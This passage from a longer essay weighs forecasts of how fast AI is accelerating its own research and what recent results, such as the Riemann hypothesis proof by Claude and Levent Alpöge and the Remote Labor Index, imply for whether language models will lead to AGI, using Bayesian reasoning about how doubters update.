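Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. Suppose that each originally contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Cotra estimates that the search for better methods must go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she allows for 2 to 3.

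Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as their labour:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the speed of research requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates a tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one, but she is very uncertain about the figure. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

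### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's report was the main reason the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

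The second milestone would count as AGI under most definitions. The forecast is far more aggressive than the LEAP panel's answers in spring 2026, which implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the first milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
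| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together but not independent, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures. If those overstate how much AI is helping, several of the dates will be too early.

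The group's own model had also not predicted the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. In August, the group had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its expectations had barely changed. A forecast that moved so far because of one report could move back if later evidence disagrees.

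### Computing limits and research judgement

Experiments take computing power, so faster researchers may have to wait for results. If a project takes five weeks of thinking and coding and five weeks of running experiments, even an infinitely fast researcher could only halve the total time. Cotra's formula allows a greater speedup because it lets labour substitute for computing power, for example by designing a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Even so, doubling the speed again would take another fourfold increase in labour if computing power for experiments did not grow.

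In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a twofold acceleration rules out the strongest versions of the argument that a fixed amount of computing power would stop the cycle from accelerating further, because extra labour has already helped a great deal. But he thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always considered more plausible. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

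Davidson adds that some methods might work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them through cheap tests. This could be a serious problem for continual learning. The remedy that Sutton and his colleagues tested worked in small networks, but even a large number of AI researchers would still need an expensive training run to find out whether something like it worked in a leading model.

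The other main doubt is whether LLMs can acquire research judgement, or "taste", the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Judgement matters more when computing power is scarce, because researchers who choose well learn more from each experiment. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which don't include deciding what to investigate. Judgement may also be slow to learn through reinforcement learning, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction is good, whereas testing a program can take seconds.

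Lifland and colleagues are more optimistic. In the typical run of their model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. But this is an inference from the pace of progress, not a direct measurement. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, which shows that it can find new ideas, but mathematicians had already decided that those problems were important. Better evidence would be an agent that chose its own research direction and, over several months, did as well as experienced researchers with the same limited computing budget.

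### What company leaders say is still needed

The heads of the leading companies broadly agree that AGI could come soon, but they disagree about what it still requires. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Amodei appears to think LLMs need the fewest additions to reach AGI. In January 2026 he forecast that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, which leaves little time to search for a new kind of system. Cotra reports that in early November his company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. A company about to sell shares has reason to impress investors, but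 it also faces legal penalties for misleading them.

Altman was already saying in early 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while, mainly because he hoped it would lead companies to agree on common limits. In the post, Pachocki expects models to gain new abilities as their loss falls, and says an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. According to Lorica, he also expects AI to contribute to these discoveries. OpenAI's leaders are therefore counting on new methods as well as larger versions of current ones.

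Hassabis has named more gaps than either of them, and in January 2026 he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. The models of that autumn progressed faster on some of these gaps, such as learning unfamiliar games, than on others, such as lasting memory.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the remaining gaps were mostly in field-specific know-how, the pipelines that connect AI to real work, and experiments, according to 虎嗅网. If so, reaching AGI would largely mean putting existing models to use. But this view gives little weight to Karpathy's complaint that the models do not keep what they learn on the job.

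None of these positions requires the strict reading. Amodei and Hassabis disagree about whether a major idea is missing, but if language models can help find the one or two breakthroughs Hassabis has in mind, the search might not delay AGI for long.

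## What happened when predictions about language models were tested

Several forecasts and bets relevant to whether LLMs will lead to AGI were settled in 2026, most of them years before their deadlines and nearly all in the models' favour. They are useful evidence because the people who made them committed to a position in advance and often gave reasons. Some doubters have since changed their minds, while others say, in some cases rightly, that the results never conflicted with their view.

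### A mathematician's bet

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize builds training environments for AI. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms, with Litt as the judge. Besiroglu would win if by March 2030 the best AI models could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The models would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance, and the computing for each paper could cost no more than $100,000.

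Litt risked $750 to win $250, so he presumably thought his chance of losing was below 25%, the break-even point. He gave some of his reasons in July 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He suspected that obstacles such as long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data kept AI from doing research, much as they kept it from doing many other jobs.

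By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced that Astra had produced significant results on long-standing problems. The deadline was still more than three and a half years away and the *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper written by AI, but he thought the models would meet the terms very soon.

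In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt explained what he had got wrong. The models had acquired some of the abilities they lacked more easily than he expected, and had turned out not to need others. He said they still lacked many of the skills that people use in research, but were so superhuman in other ways that they could compensate. This is a problem for any argument that LLMs won't lead to AGI because they lack certain abilities, since the argument must also show that other abilities can't substitute for the missing ones.

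He was also wrong to imagine that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, as one might expect of a person. The models' best work in August covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. Success at one expert task is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person.

### A prize problem by 2040

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That year the institute behind the LEAP panel asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, another by 2040. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Those with low forecasts often argued that the LLM paradigm could not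 do it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster calls the phrase "substantially assisting" highly subjective. To address this, the institute left the decision to five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field.

The first result came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that the solution covers fluids under a smooth external force and the case without such a force remains open. He puts the computing cost at $15 million or more, at least 150 times the budget in Litt's bet.

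People contributed too, though they disagree about how much. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations. According to Aaronson, everyone agrees that the work builds on an approach by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On any of these accounts, it is hard to deny that AI helped substantially.

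A 60% forecast is consistent with the event happening, but it implies that an early success was unlikely. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. For an expert who gave 81%, the yearly chance is about 10%, and for one who gave 30%, it is about 2%. A success within roughly a year should therefore have surprised almost the whole panel, though the most optimistic quarter had implicitly given it at least four times the probability that the most sceptical quarter had.

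Forecasters on Metaculus were no bolder. In November 2025, the 230 people who had answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires AI to solve a prize problem by itself and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. It is doubtful that the Navier–Stokes result meets this stricter standard, because people contributed to the work.

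### The Riemann hypothesis

Two months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important problem in mathematics. It concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that, as you count higher, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

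In July 2025, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In August 2026, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to attempt one. It failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

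Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the announcement on November 20. He adds that many forecasters rarely update their answers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still far from 2026. Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

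Anthropic may well have been right about its August techniques. But how close a proof was also depended on how capable the models were, and they were improving quickly. In October, AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis that has most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

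The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, have "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Alpöge said that a version in ordinary language would fill about 60,000 pages. He has not released that version, so mathematicians have yet to work out the ideas for themselves.

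### What the human contributed

Alpöge chose the direction. In the letter Mowshowitz quotes, he says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. The letter's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on October 6, so another company's model had also contributed earlier work. It ends on November 16, less than six weeks later.

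From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives one example for specialists. An older proof of a related theorem relies on multiplicity, roughly the same solution counting several times, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. The new proof imitates it by chaining many copies of a construction called a theta lift. For a sum of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, so the chain gets longer as the sum does. Alpöge expected this to astonish fellow mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

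Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thinks current AI could not have done this alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that if AGI had arrived, a mathematician would not have needed to guide the process. The failed attempt in August gives him some support, although the models had three more months to improve. Alpöge supplied research judgement, an ability that METR's estimate of faster AI research leaves out.

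The distinction hardly matters for the LEAP question, because AI did far more than assist. Claude is a language model, and Alpöge credits it with many of the decisive steps, so the panelists who argued that the LLM paradigm could not do it were wrong. The proof is also evidence that LLMs could help discover AGI, even if Claude didn't do everything, because researchers would guide that search too, at least at first. It is weaker evidence that a language model could run a research programme by itself.

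### Task length, exam scores and paid work

Other forecasts concerned ordinary benchmarks. The median LEAP expert forecast that METR's measure of task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That soon looked too low, because in May Mythos was at 3 hours and 6 minutes and had already covered 84% of the expected increase. The public's median forecast was lower, at 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Mythos passed that before the survey closed. The public did not expect eight hours until 2037.

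The panel had also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of math problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which was not part of the forecast.

These results mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on messier work, real freelance projects, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

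That is a sixteenfold rise, but the best system still fails on nearly six in ten projects. Astra answered almost every problem on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but satisfactorily completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. This contrast fits what Litt learned about models. It is also evidence against treating success in mathematics as a sign that AI can now do most desk jobs.

Some believers' forecasts also look too bold. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year. That year is almost over, and when Notion and its partners surveyed engineers in May and June, only 32% agreed that software engineering was a solved problem. Models have improved since then, but the best ones still fail at most freelance projects.

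### Why one result moves some people and not others

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what they imply for the LLM path. Part of the reason is that a result supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than its rivals did. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(result, if the LLM path works) ÷ P(result, if it fails)

Suppose someone gives large language models a 25% chance of leading to AGI, or odds of 1 to 3. She thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 was three times as likely if they lead to AGI as if they don't. The proof therefore triples her odds, which raises her estimate to 50%. A doubter also starts at 25%, but his theory has always allowed for language models that excel at mathematics. He thinks the proof was equally likely either way, so he stays at 25%.

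He may have been just as astonished as she was. Surprise depends on how unlikely the result seemed overall, but the change in her belief about the LLM path depends only on the ratio of the two chances. She could have put them at 30% and 10%, or at 0.3% and 0.1%, and the ratio would still be three. Both people are reasoning correctly from different starting points, and reminding him how famous the problem was will not change his mind.

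Real doubters usually have several reasons at once. Imagine one who divides his belief among three theories:

| Theory | Belief before | Chance it gave the proof | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs will lead to AGI | 25% | 3% | 35% |
| LLMs cannot do original research | 30% | 0.1% | 1% |
| LLMs excel only where a machine can check their work | 45% | 3% | 63% |

The proof nearly eliminates the second theory, but most of his belief in it shifts to the third, so his belief in the LLM path rises by only ten points. He has changed his mind a great deal about why LLMs will fall short but much less about whether they will, so a friend might think he had ignored the evidence.

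Each further result of the same kind would add less evidence. If Navier–Stokes, the October theorem and the Riemann hypothesis each counted as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of three, a person who began at 25% would end at 90%. But all three are proofs that a machine can check, so anyone who thinks such work is a special case would have learned most of what they could from the first. Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that earlier successes might have been on problems that happened to suit AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the solved problems were just easy ones for AI, but it doesn't address the suspicion that mathematics itself is unusually easy for AI.

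For doubters who think LLMs can only master tasks that a program can check, the Remote Labor Index is better evidence than a proof of the most famous theorem in mathematics. No program can check most freelance work, so their theory did not predict the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the index. They could reply that companies now train their models on similar projects or with other models as graders, and that the remaining failures are the hard part. Each reply makes the theory harder to refute, which is a reason to believe it a little less.

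People can also overreact. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the odds of anyone resolving P versus NP, another of the prize problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week on a real-money market. He thought 5% was too low but that the rise went too far.

### Which doubters had said so beforehand

Doubters who don't change their minds after a result are reasoning soundly only if their theory allowed that result before it happened, and wasn't just chosen afterward to fit it.

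The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was consistent with what LeCun had already said, so it gave him no reason to change his mind. On October 12, 2026, more than five weeks before the proof was announced, he said in Seoul that programming and mathematics suit LLMs. At the same event he said that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with household tasks a ten-year-old can do without training, according to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. But he made these remarks after the Navier–Stokes result, so they don't show that he expected it.

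LeCun's contrast between text and the physical world belongs to a much older tradition, so it would be unfair to say he invented it to explain away a theorem. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors did much worse. By that reasoning, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error per line would make a proof of 17.4 million lines practically impossible. The proof succeeded because Lean catches mistakes, which LeCun's formula doesn't account for. His conclusion about the physical world could still be right, but this argument gives it less support.

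LeCun also made the stronger claim that day that, apart from mathematics and software development, current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is a good claim to test because he specified the exceptions in advance. Less than a month later, Anthropic reported that its new models had settled two open questions about black holes and designed three electronic devices that worked. The black hole results might count as mathematics. The devices are harder for him to explain, unless designing a new circuit from known principles counts as replaying knowledge. If it does, then much of engineers' paid work is also replaying knowledge, and AI could meet several definitions of AGI by doing it very well.

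Marcus also says that he expected something like this, having predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. His position certainly allowed for it by October 7, 2026, the day after OpenAI released a large batch of new results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever", and complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. One more theorem could not settle that question, so he was consistent in not changing his view in November.

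His argument after the proof is less careful. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when IBM's computer used brute force that did not generalise. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas developers use Claude models for programming, research and freelance work. He is more convincing when he points out that Mathlib, which has more than two million lines of checked mathematics, took hundreds of people years to build, and that biology and business have nothing like it.

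The LEAP panelists who said the LLM paradigm could not solve a prize problem have the most to revise, because they had ruled out this result. Litt had also named obstacles, but he revised his view before he had to.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise another objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude have not yet produced one. Critics made a similar objection in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The objection is about what mathematics is for. The 17.4 million lines still establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a language model found much of the argument.

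Aaronson is impatient with such responses. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium ones. When it did, he says, people answered that nobody had ever denied AI could do that, and that they would reconsider when it did the next thing. He calls this a "shell game", because these people had denied it, and admits that he too was wrong about how great a challenge AI would become. He thinks that if the news of recent weeks had been sent back twenty years, it would plainly have looked like the start of an AI singularity, a period of runaway technological change.

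His complaint is fair against anyone who named the prize problems as their standard and then dropped it, but not against someone who has always used household chores as the standard. The test also has a weakness, because people in 2006 may have chosen mathematics as the sign of general intelligence because they assumed that a machine able to do it could do nearly everything else. Litt made a similar, narrower assumption about *Annals* papers, and it was false. Someone who learns that a standard measured less than they thought can honestly abandon it, but should then say what would replace it.

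LeCun has come close to doing that. Aaronson, who thinks the singularity has already begun, says he still unloads his own dishwasher. If a robot running mainly on a language model could do that job in an unfamiliar kitchen without training for it, LeCun's theory currently includes no exception that would account for the result.
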